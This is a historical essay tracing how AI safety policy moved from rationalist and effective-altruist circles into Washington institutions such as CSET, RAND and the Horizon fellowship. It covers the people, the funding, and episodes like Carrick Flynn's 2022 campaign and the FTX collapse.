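# How AI safety policy moved from rationalist and effective-altruist communities to professional institutions in Washington

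## Who first took up AI risk, and how did they regard government?

AI safety policy is work on laws, government programmes and public institutions meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is a young profession. In 2018 the research group most devoted to the subject, at the University of Oxford, had five full-time researchers. By the end of 2026 the field had think tanks, fellowships, lobbying groups and election funds, many of them in Washington.

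Concern about AI risk is older than the AI safety policy profession and developed in two overlapping communities. The rationalist community formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members care about sound reasoning and about the danger of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement use evidence and argument to try to find how to do the most good, and they came to rank AI among their top causes.

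Both communities talk a great deal about existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. Anyone who counts future generations will give such a risk enormous weight even at a low probability. That explains why a few dozen people with small budgets thought they were working on the most important problem in the world. It also helps explain their caution about tactics, since a mistake might be irreversible.

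### Origins, 2000 to 2014

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to hasten superhuman AI. Within a few years he had concluded that it would be lethal by default, and the institute took up what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it rewrites itself. Much of the early discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list he ran in the early 2000s and named after "shock level four", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person could discuss calmly. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research, the effort to make AI act in line with human values, back to Yudkowsky's work there.

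Bostrom gave the same worry an academic home when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. His 2003 paper had popularised the "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them, including people. It would kill people without malice, because it could use their atoms to make paperclips.

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI sponsored. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), a critical essay by a blogger who had watched the scene for nearly twenty years, traces the start of the rationalist community to this blog. LessWrong followed in February 2009 as a forum where any member could post and vote.

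Effective altruism first focused on global poverty, and its early favourites were malaria nets and deworming pills. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump’s AI villain*, trace the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, named after the number of working hours in a career, which advises people on which jobs do the most good. Since 2025 it has focused chiefly on jobs to do with AI.

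AI got onto the list through a general test that effective altruists apply to any cause: how large is the problem, how few people work on it, and can extra work make headway? Not everyone thought it passed. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on LessWrong in 2012 that donors should not give to the Singularity Institute. Four years later Open Philanthropy, the foundation he by then led, made AI risk a major focus. Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna mainly finance and which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. (It is also the main funder of Transformer.)

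The rationalists began with superintelligence and built a community around the kind of thinking they thought it demanded. The effective altruists arrived at AI by comparing causes, and in principle would leave it for a better one. They also tended to treat any problem as a matter of careers and grants, which the rationalists mostly did not, and this mattered a good deal once the problem was how to staff a policy field. Rao groups both communities into one "EA formation" and thinks that arguments about who belongs "rapidly become scholastic". That seems fair enough for the period after 2018, when the same donors paid for most of the institutions, but it obscures these earlier differences.

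Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the argument to people who had never read a rationalist blog. He argued that the first machine to far exceed human intelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so its makers would need to work out how to control it beforehand. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the whole community as "very fringe".

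### Why most of them kept away from government

The phrase "politics is the mind-killer" was common on LessWrong in these years. It comes from the title of an essay Yudkowsky published in February 2007. He wrote that our ancestors could end up dead if they were on the losing side of a political argument, and that people still argue as if this were true. They treat arguments as "soldiers", backing every argument for their own side, good or bad, and people who weigh evidence well as scientists stop doing so in politics. He advised writers who wanted to make a point about rationality to avoid contemporary politics, and to use Louis XVI if they needed a political example.

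The essay is about how to learn to reason. It doesn't discuss AI policy, and Yudkowsky added that he was not telling anyone to be apolitical. But it helped set a norm of conversation, and a community that treats party politics as a hazard to clear thinking will probably not produce many people who know how a congressional committee works. Some members thought the norm did harm. One responded in 2012 with a post called "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer", and another asked in 2019 whether the slogan had itself been a mind-killer.

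In a chapter on AI in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) made the argument that bears directly on government. He sorted strategies against a danger by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single party defects, as a worldwide agreement to give up a technology usually would. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a legislature, most voters, or most countries. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money to finish a particular task. He observed that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. His advice to those who would not give their whole lives to a majoritarian campaign was "don't bother; and just one life devoted won't be enough, either."

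Yudkowsky argued that which strategies could work depended on how AI developed. If AI improved gradually and one bad system could do only limited damage, ordinary law would be enough. He even sketched some statutes, which might make researchers report publicly how they keep their systems friendly, or penalise those whose systems cause harm. But if the first system to cross some threshold of self-improvement could outpace everything else on Earth, a law would offer no protection unless everyone obeyed it, and some team would have to get the design right on the first try. He thought such a jump likely and planned for it, but added that if it did not come, one could switch to a strategy aimed at the majority of AIs. His low opinion of legislation therefore rested on how fast he expected AI to improve, and a reader who expected slower progress could accept his reasoning and still favour regulation.

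His institute took the same position two years later. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called in 2000 for global limits on dangerous technologies, including AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) replied that AI's benefits, and the competitive edge it would give, would make "a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce", and that the institute therefore worked mainly on Friendly AI. They also expected that an AI with human-level research ability might reach superintelligence faster than policy-makers could devise safeguards. In October 2013, in a discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem on its own and that he did not expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do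 it." The plan that followed was for theorists, workshops and fundraising. The institute later campaigned for governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and colleagues had also warned of an AI arms race that the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win. In 2013 Bostrom, his FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, who had co-written the 2010 paper, built a small mathematical model of such a race. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the odds of avoiding disaster. Disaster became more likely with more teams and more enmity between them. Less obviously, information also raised the risk, because a team that can see how close its rivals are knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. To someone persuaded by this, telling presidents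 and generals that superintelligence would give its owner enormous power looked like a way to draw them into the race.

The model is a weak reason for silence. It contains no regulator, so it cannot show whether regulation would slow a race or start one. Silence also helps only if governments would otherwise fail to notice AI, and in 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its own report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

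By 2017 the most common reason for holding back was that nobody knew what to ask for. Carrick Flynn, who had been the main recruiter at FHI for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, explained this on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn 2017). He reported "a wide consensus in the community", which he shared, that apart from a few robust recommendations it was important not to propose concrete policy too early. He could not say whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents, which would make them pay for damage even if they had not been careless.

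He thought a wrong answer could be hard to reverse, because it is difficult to get a legislature to pass the exact opposite of a law you have just lobbied for. "It is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it," he said. He wanted more of what he called disentanglement research, which turns a vague, tangled question into several that ordinary researchers can study. He named Bostrom as the model of someone who could do it and admitted that he had tried and failed himself. Until more people succeeded, he thought, the work of carrying out policy was "mostly stalled".

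Flynn's post is good evidence of what people at the centre of the community believed. Twelve colleagues commented on his drafts, among them Karnofsky, Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe, and he recorded in endnotes where reviewers disagreed. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed". The weakness in its argument is that waiting is risky too. Laws that others write in the meantime are also hard to reverse, and a group that stays out of policymaking until its strategy is clear may have no standing when it enters. Flynn partly recognised this. He thought the community might have only a very narrow window in which to mobilise, and he wanted its members in place before that window opened.

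The caution lasted. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, told newcomers to spend their first few years learning how government works and meeting people "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". Its authors cited the unilateralist's curse, a result that Bostrom and colleagues had worked out at Oxford. If ten well-meaning people each decide separately whether to take some risky step, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic of the ten favours it, even when the other nine are right to hold back. The lesson they drew was to defer to the group. (The curse has a mirror image, in which any one member can veto a good idea, and a community that defers by habit is exposed to that one.)

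### Those who disagreed

Interest in policy never vanished, even at MIRI. Shulman gave a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions in 2009, and Yudkowsky and colleagues included methods for international cooperation in a list of research programmes they wanted others to take up. In September, MIRI (2013) asked on its blog how well we should expect policy makers to handle the invention of human-level AI, a question it called policy-relevant. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the proposals then in circulation, covering actions that society might take as well as ways of designing the machines. These people studied how government might affect the problem, but hardly any of them tried to change what it did.

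A few people outside the research institutes thought the fear of publicity was overdone. *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a post on Zach Freitas-Groff's blog, disputed the claim that involving the public would backfire because lay supporters would explain the issue badly and it would become partisan. The post argued that polarization comes from confrontational outreach, that careful and friendly outreach need not cause it, and that the gains may outweigh the polarization even where it occurs. It conceded that outreach about superintelligence itself might not help.

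*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by another participant in 2023, describes how often people close to the subject had imagined humanity "asleep at the wheel", with no serious regulation unless their own circle brought it about. By then the author expected substantial regulation by default, and wanted effective altruists to work on making it good. The post was written with hindsight, the year after ChatGPT was released, but it reveals a gap in the earlier reasoning. Yudkowsky had doubted that a small group could move the world's governments, but had given less thought to what governments would do if the technology itself alarmed their voters.

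### The turn to policy, 2017 and 2018

The change began as career advice. 80,000 Hours opened its podcast on 6 June 2017 by interviewing Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at FHI, in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin 2017). It had just published his long *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Brundage separated short-term AI policy, such as liability for driverless cars and biased algorithms, from long-term policy, such as the safety of human-level AI and the instability it might cause between states. AI policy work already existed, but he estimated that less than 10% of it dealt with highly capable future systems, so very little of it concerned catastrophe.

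Brundage recommended working in government. He argued that people in higher positions in a government or a major AI company are likelier to shape policy as AI matures, so he advised readers to aim for the most influential post they could get and to change agencies when the political climate changed. He thought advocacy could wait, given "the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote". A later edition of the guide has a "nearly comprehensive" list of eight places to do long-term policy research. He placed only one of them in Washington, the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. He was unsure where in government such work might best be done, but gave the defence and intelligence research agencies and the White House science office as examples.

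Flynn reached similar advice from gloomier premises. He thought most people who wanted to help could not yet do so directly, and should meanwhile build careers in positions of influence, "especially the US federal" government, so they would be ready when the research produced a direction. Placing people first and deciding later what they should do there is a somewhat odd plan, though it makes more sense given how Washington works.

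A federal law starts as a bill that a member introduces in the House of Representatives or the Senate. A committee decides whether to take it up, and most bills go no further. To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in identical words and then get the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Members vote on far more subjects than they can study, so they rely on staff. House rules allow a member 18 permanent employees, and one young aide may cover technology together with several unrelated subjects. Committees have more specialised staff, who write much of the text. Congress often legislates in general terms and leaves the detail to federal agencies, which propose rules, take public comments and issue final versions. The president steers the agencies through appointments, executive orders and budget requests. Think tanks supply studies, draft language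 and people ready to take jobs when an administration changes. Lobbyists bring members information and arguments on behalf of companies, unions or causes, and remind them which constituents care about an issue. Under tax law, a nonprofit that is a 501(c)(3) charity may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates, while a 501(c)(4) may lobby freely and do some electoral work. At almost every stage the outcome depends on the few people who hold the relevant jobs and on whom they trust, and it takes time to get such a job or earn that trust.

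These people still lacked a body of research to draw on, and Dafoe set out to provide one. An assistant professor of political science at Yale with a post at FHI, he called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" in a 2017 talk to effective altruists in Boston. He drafted a research agenda that July and published it in August 2018. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) defined the new field by contrast with AI safety, an older field that deals with the technical questions of how people build AI. AI governance deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use AI, and with whether they have the incentives, time, training and support to do it well.

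He divided the research into three clusters. The first covers the technical landscape: what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. The second covers the politics among companies, governments, researchers and publics, including how a race between them starts and might end. The third covers ideals, meaning the institutions people would choose if they could. Misaligned superintelligence, the rationalists' original concern, is one of four sources of catastrophe he described. The others are durable totalitarianism built on surveillance and automated weapons, war between great powers, and a slow erosion of human values as competitors give up whatever does not help them win.

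Dafoe's view of institutions would also have looked strange in the Singularity Institute's papers. He wrote that building the right ones is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks, and that without them it might take a technical miracle. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his co-authors had put the technical solution first because they thought a treaty would not hold. Dafoe did not refute them or estimate how likely good institutions were, but he shifted the object of study from the machine to the people racing to build it. He still had input from the older community, and thanked Yudkowsky and MIRI's director Nate Soares for it, alongside Karnofsky, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI) and Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy.

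The agenda did not solve Flynn's problem. Dafoe said that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for policy guidance, but he offered them about fifty pages of questions and warned them not to expect strong advice about which questions to work on.

Allan Dafoe's group took the name Center for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, in 2018. In an interview that year for 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he put its size at "almost a dozen". That must include part-timers and affiliates, since GovAI's annual report for 2018 counts five full-time researchers. Its parent, FHI, had just won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave GovAI $276,000. Members gave six talks at that year's EA Global conferences, so the new field's audience was still largely the effective-altruist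 movement that funded it.

It had started to reach other audiences. More than 50 news outlets covered *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report led by Brundage on how criminals and states might exploit AI. Most of the dealings with governments that GovAI listed that year were European. Dafoe appeared at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and the German government invited Sophie-Charlotte Fischer to join its delegation on AI to China. The American entry was an invitation to Jeffrey Ding, who had written a report on China's AI strategy, to lecture to Washington policy circles at Georgetown University.

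## How were the first Washington institutions built between 2018 and 2022?

In 2018, the year Jeffrey Ding was invited to Georgetown, Congress separately sought advice on AI. That summer's defence act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body of 15 people. Congress told them to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence, as quoted in Chinascope. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce picked the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021), and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. The commissioners started work in March 2019 and had received more than 200 briefings by November.

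The commissioners approved their final report in March 2021. Schmidt and his vice chair wrote in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Inside Defense noted at the time that competition with China shaped most of the findings.

Washington wanted AI expertise before effective altruists arrived. Mark Beall, who helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told VentureBeat in 2024 that officials were working on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". But few people understood both machine learning and how the government worked. One of the 15 commissioners understood both, and he had also spent part of his career at the Future of Humanity Institute.

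### Jason Matheny's route into government

Jason Matheny began in global health, working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. After scientists built a polio virus from its chemical constituents in 2002, he started to worry that somebody would do the same with smallpox, or make something worse. He moved into defence against engineered threats, which led him to FHI. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), he applied the usual argument about future generations, using the cost-effectiveness of stopping an asteroid as a worked example.

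He then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and later became its director. In a June 2017 talk to effective altruists, he said that people such as Bostrom were better at the research than he was, so he had looked for a way to get them more money, and the government had a lot of it (Matheny 2017). IARPA's programme managers, typically in their thirties, each controlled tens of millions of dollars. One had more than $50 million for screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

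He also said that someone with a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision influences a billion dollars in expectation, and that he had seen quite junior staff in that position. This estimate is a bit generous because it ignores the chance that the junior official pushes the decision the wrong way, but it described government work in the expected-value terms his audience already used for malaria nets. "We are nowhere near the saturation point", he told them, and he asked anyone interested in national security to get in touch.

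### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Matheny as director. It was the foundation's largest grant up to then. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that people reacted to the idea of an entire organisation for technology and national security by asking, "Like, four people?" By July CSET had about thirty people, far more than GovAI.

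Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected calls for government action on AI to become more frequent and thought the result would depend on details nobody could yet foresee, so it considered good advice for the people who would decide the most useful thing to fund. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary whom Dafoe had thanked, had argued in a report called *Technology Roulette* that defence officials tend to treat technological superiority as if it were security. Superiority does not prevent accidents, or dangers that arise from the behaviour of a whole system, such as an arms race. Open Philanthropy agreed, and thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make the risks from AI much worse.

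The foundation also listed reservations about the $55 million grant, the biggest investment anyone in these communities had made in AI policy. It thought the grant might be premature, because nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well enough to give useful advice. It also worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might bring on regulation too early, which could do harm. Flynn had expressed the same caution in 2017.

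The centre took offices next to the Capitol, and Matheny hired people who were already trusted in Washington. William Hannas had been the lead analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch. Dewey Murdick, who ran data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Of the seven founding team members Open Philanthropy described, only Toner had a biography that included work in the rationalist or effective-altruist communities. She had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and then an affiliate of GovAI while living in Beijing.

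Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, has a theory that CSET exists only because of Matheny. Schneider had spent years telling CSET's funders that competition with China mattered, but they worried that even talking about a race would speed it up. He thinks only somebody they trusted could change their minds. Toner also gives Matheny a large share of the credit in an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin and Harris, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, 2019), along with Georgetown's reputation and the demand she saw among officials.

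#### Why chips, talent and China

CSET's research programme had little in common with the Singularity Institute's papers. Soon after the launch, Matheny described three lines of research in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. The first compared countries' investment, publications, data and computing hardware. The second tracked how talent and knowledge moved across borders and examined how trade and immigration rules should respond. The third, the only one that came close to the danger that had led Open Philanthropy to fund CSET, examined how AI would affect other strategic technologies and how rivals could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

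Part of the explanation is that Matheny worried more about the weakness of the AI of 2019 than about its power, since he thought an undergraduate could fool or break most systems. He said they were more likely to produce "digital Flubber" than Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. Toner similarly tried to keep conversations realistic by suggesting that people replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any claim about it to see if the sentence still made sense.

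Officials also shaped CSET's work. Toner said that CSET chose many of its topics from conversations with them, and at that time they mostly asked about China. They wanted to know, for example, how well the United States was attracting AI researchers. Her colleagues collected figures on where students and researchers moved, then worked out specific changes to the H-1B visa and the green card process. She expected little of the centre's value to come from brilliant new ideas. Officials had the power to decide but no time to work out the options, so a think tank could help by giving them three workable changes.

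A typical project took several months and produced a long report, along with a shorter version or a newspaper article. Staff used the report as a reason to ask for meetings. They also answered quick questions from particular offices. A team of data scientists gathered research papers, investment records and job postings, on the theory that intelligence agencies had neglected such material because it was public.

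Safety did come into this work, in a form officials could use. CSET urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, to build a national test bed for AI and to develop standards for safety and reliability. Toner also tried to talk people out of bad ideas about China. She told a congressional commission that AI was a general-purpose technology whose researchers shared nearly everything online, and that anyone who treated it as a widget to lock inside the country's borders would make mistakes. (Her argument has less force for computer chips, which are physical goods, and CSET was writing about export controls on chipmaking by 2020.)

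Open Philanthropy had published its worries about superintelligence, and most of the people doing the China work did not share the older communities' expectations, so the work was hardly a cover for those worries. Toner said in 2025 that she came from the AI safety community but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth, was near. She added that existing systems had until recently been too different from hypothetical ones for CSET's methods, which require something to measure.

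The choice had a drawback. Open Philanthropy had wanted a voice against the fixation on superiority, but a centre that answers officials' questions will spend much of its time on who is ahead. Matheny's own commission concluded that "we must win the AI competition". CSET may have made that competition better informed and somewhat less reckless, but the results it reported in 2021 aren't enough to tell. It counted more than 50 full-time staff, over 120 reports, citations by the White House, the NSCAI and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and former employees in Congress and the White House. Those figures are good evidence that officials were reading its work, but they don't show whether anyone became more worried about accidents.

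Open Philanthropy was satisfied and gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021. A larger grant that August, which Open Philanthropy lists as $38.9 million and CSET announced as $42 million, brought the total above $100 million. In *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, Murdick, by then the director, told the student newspaper The Hoya that the first grant "was basically a risk" and the new one was a validation. The main other funder was the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large general-purpose charity, whose contribution CSET put at $5 million over five years. CSET now had a conventional staff and reputation but still relied on Open Philanthropy for nearly all its money.

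### From the White House to RAND

In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left in March 2021 for the Biden White House, where he held senior technology posts in both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The foundation gave CSET more money five months later, which suggests that the center no longer depended on its founder. Preparing people for government had been one of CSET's stated purposes from the start, and its director became the most prominent example.

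Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founding fellows, into government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The act lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". A co-founder of the Horizon fellowship, which places technologists in congressional offices and agencies, also came from CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

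In July 2022 Matheny, who had founded CSET, became president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s. When Wiblin asked Toner in 2019 which earlier success CSET hoped to repeat, she named RAND's early work on nuclear deterrence. Open Philanthropy, which had funded CSET, also funded RAND.

The first gift, in April 2023, was for $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy left it to Matheny's discretion, and he used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Another $10.5 million followed in October. He spent it on the same two projects and also on RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay for many of these grants. Good Ventures lists two further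 gifts of $2.5 million each, one in April 2024 (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*) and one in May 2025 (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). A further $6 million went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, following another gift in July 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Excluding that July gift, the total is $27 million.

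Matheny could allocate all five grants as he chose. Foundations usually fund a research institute's projects or general running costs, but here the donor was relying on Matheny's judgement. It explained the early grants by citing its high opinion of his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's separate grant to RAND for the researcher Andrew Lohn to explore methods of AI assurance was $30,751.

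The gifts drew criticism after RAND staff helped with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding a full account of RAND's part in the order. Cruz considered the order a scheme to control speech. He correctly put the gifts at $16 million in 2023, but some of his other claims were wrong or out of date. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, though Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Cruz also listed Matheny as a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Matheny had left the trust at the end of 2023.

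RAND did not become an effective-altruist organisation in the process. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, publicly called the argument over effective altruism a distraction for AI policy. He told VentureBeat that he would "invite anyone to try to push an ideological agenda" there, because RAND was not set up for it. That is one employee's opinion, but he gave it under his own name while working for Matheny. Toner cited RAND's large effort on technology and security as evidence that other think tanks had adopted CSET's model.

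### The Flynn campaign

While Matheny was in the White House, another wealthy donor tried a much quicker route, election spending. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest backers, had made a fortune by founding the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. For the 2022 elections, he gave $23 million of the first $28 million raised by Protect Our Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

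Its main beneficiary was Carrick Flynn, the former FHI recruiter who had warned in 2017 against proposing policy too early. He was now seeking the Democratic nomination for a new congressional district in Oregon. He campaigned on preventing pandemics rather than on AI, and his campaign manager, Avital Balwit, presented him as an expert on the subject, according to Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022).

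By late April the super PAC had spent more than $7 million on Flynn. No other congressional candidate in the country had attracted even half as much outside money, and OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* (2022) reported that "pretty much everyone" was wondering why. Flynn's campaign said it didn't know either. The House Majority PAC, which exists to elect Democrats to the House, then also backed him in a crowded Democratic primary. His rivals were furious. The East Oregonian's *Oregon congressional candidate has attracted $6M from national PACs* (2022) describes their anger and includes the question of why the group would "put their thumb on the scale". Flynn made light of it all. In a podcast clip broadcast by NPR's Grisales, he said he found a picture of himself as the Manchurian Candidate "hilarious".

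Some of the money reached the race indirectly. Justice Unites Us, a new super PAC meant to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white, and nothing on anyone else. Reporting deadlines let it withhold the source of the money until after the vote. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) identified the source as Protect Our Future.

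On 17 May Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state representative. A count published the next day in *Candidate supported by Bankman-Fried-linked PAC loses Oregon primary* (2022) gave her 38% and him 19%, ahead of seven other candidates. Estimates of the outside spending range from just over $12 million from super PACs, in OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022), to $14 million from all sources, or more than $1,200 for each vote Flynn won, in Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022). Protect Our Future alone spent over $11 million, which an OpenSecrets researcher quoted by Protos called several times the previous record for one group in one House primary.

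Willamette Week blamed Flynn's loss on how he campaigned. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and party leaders had little idea who he was. Salinas and the other candidates could point out that he had less government experience than four of the women running against him. Once reporters traced the money to Bankman-Fried, it dominated the headlines. The advertising helped an unknown candidate finish second of nine, but it also gave his opponents their best argument against him, which he could not answer with more advertising.

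CSET's $55 million over five years came to $11 million a year, about what Bankman-Fried's Protect Our Future spent on this one primary. CSET also grew fast, which it could do because Matheny, Hannas and the others had already spent years earning their credentials, mostly at public expense, before Open Philanthropy funded them. Flynn had a background in research but no comparable standing with the voters he needed, and money could not buy him that between January and May.

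A losing campaign also leaves very little behind, while a think tank that misjudges a topic can publish on another one next month, and its staff keep their contacts. But had Flynn won, the field would have had a vote in Congress and an office to staff, which reports cannot provide, so one defeat with a poor candidate is weak evidence against electoral politics in general. It is better evidence about the risks of visible ties to effective altruism. CSET worked under Georgetown's name, with former intelligence officers as its public faces. The Flynn campaign never presented itself as effective altruist, but the candidate had recruited for one of the movement's main institutes and the money came from its best-known billionaire, Bankman-Fried, which tied the movement's reputation to his.

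### After FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried the next month, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had started in February 2022 and supported many of the same causes as Open Philanthropy, including AI. Its entire staff resigned as the company fell, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. The collapse left people working on AI risk with one very large donor, Open Philanthropy, instead of two. Open Philanthropy made its first gift to RAND five months after the collapse. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI by October 2023.

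The damage to reputation lasted longer, and founders of new groups began to play down their origins. Daniel Colson, who started an AI policy institute in August 2023, had once helped run a project to put an effective-altruist group in every college. Matsakis reported that he was trying to distance himself from the movement and that he said anonymous donors from technology and finance had provided his initial funding. This had limited success, since she looked up his old speaker biography and still described most of the new think tanks as linked to effective altruism.

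The field kept growing after the scandal. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and members of Congress who had never heard of Bankman-Fried's philosophy wanted somebody to explain the technology to them. Demand for the field's expertise rose just as its name became an embarrassment, so it is nearly impossible to say how much influence the field lost because of the collapse. CSET and RAND could meet that demand under names that had nothing to do with FTX. But the field did not try election spending on that scale again until 2026.

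## How do people from the field get jobs in government?

Jason Matheny worked in government science for years before he could bring other people into government. Most AI experts have no such background. Since 2022, they have usually entered through policy fellowships, which train people and pay them to work temporarily in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the fellowship most closely connected with AI safety.

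Remco Zwetsloot, co-founder and director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, saw the need for it in 2019 while recruiting staff for CSET. As he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), many people knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. He tried to advise those without policy experience but knew of very few programmes to send them to.

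Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try out a fellowship. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity, so the first fellows started work in 2022 under Open Philanthropy's own Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy put the cost at $2,869,940 for 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including the cost of running the programme. Ten fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Only five went into government, two to Congress and three to executive agencies, while the other ten went to think tanks. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and took over the programme.

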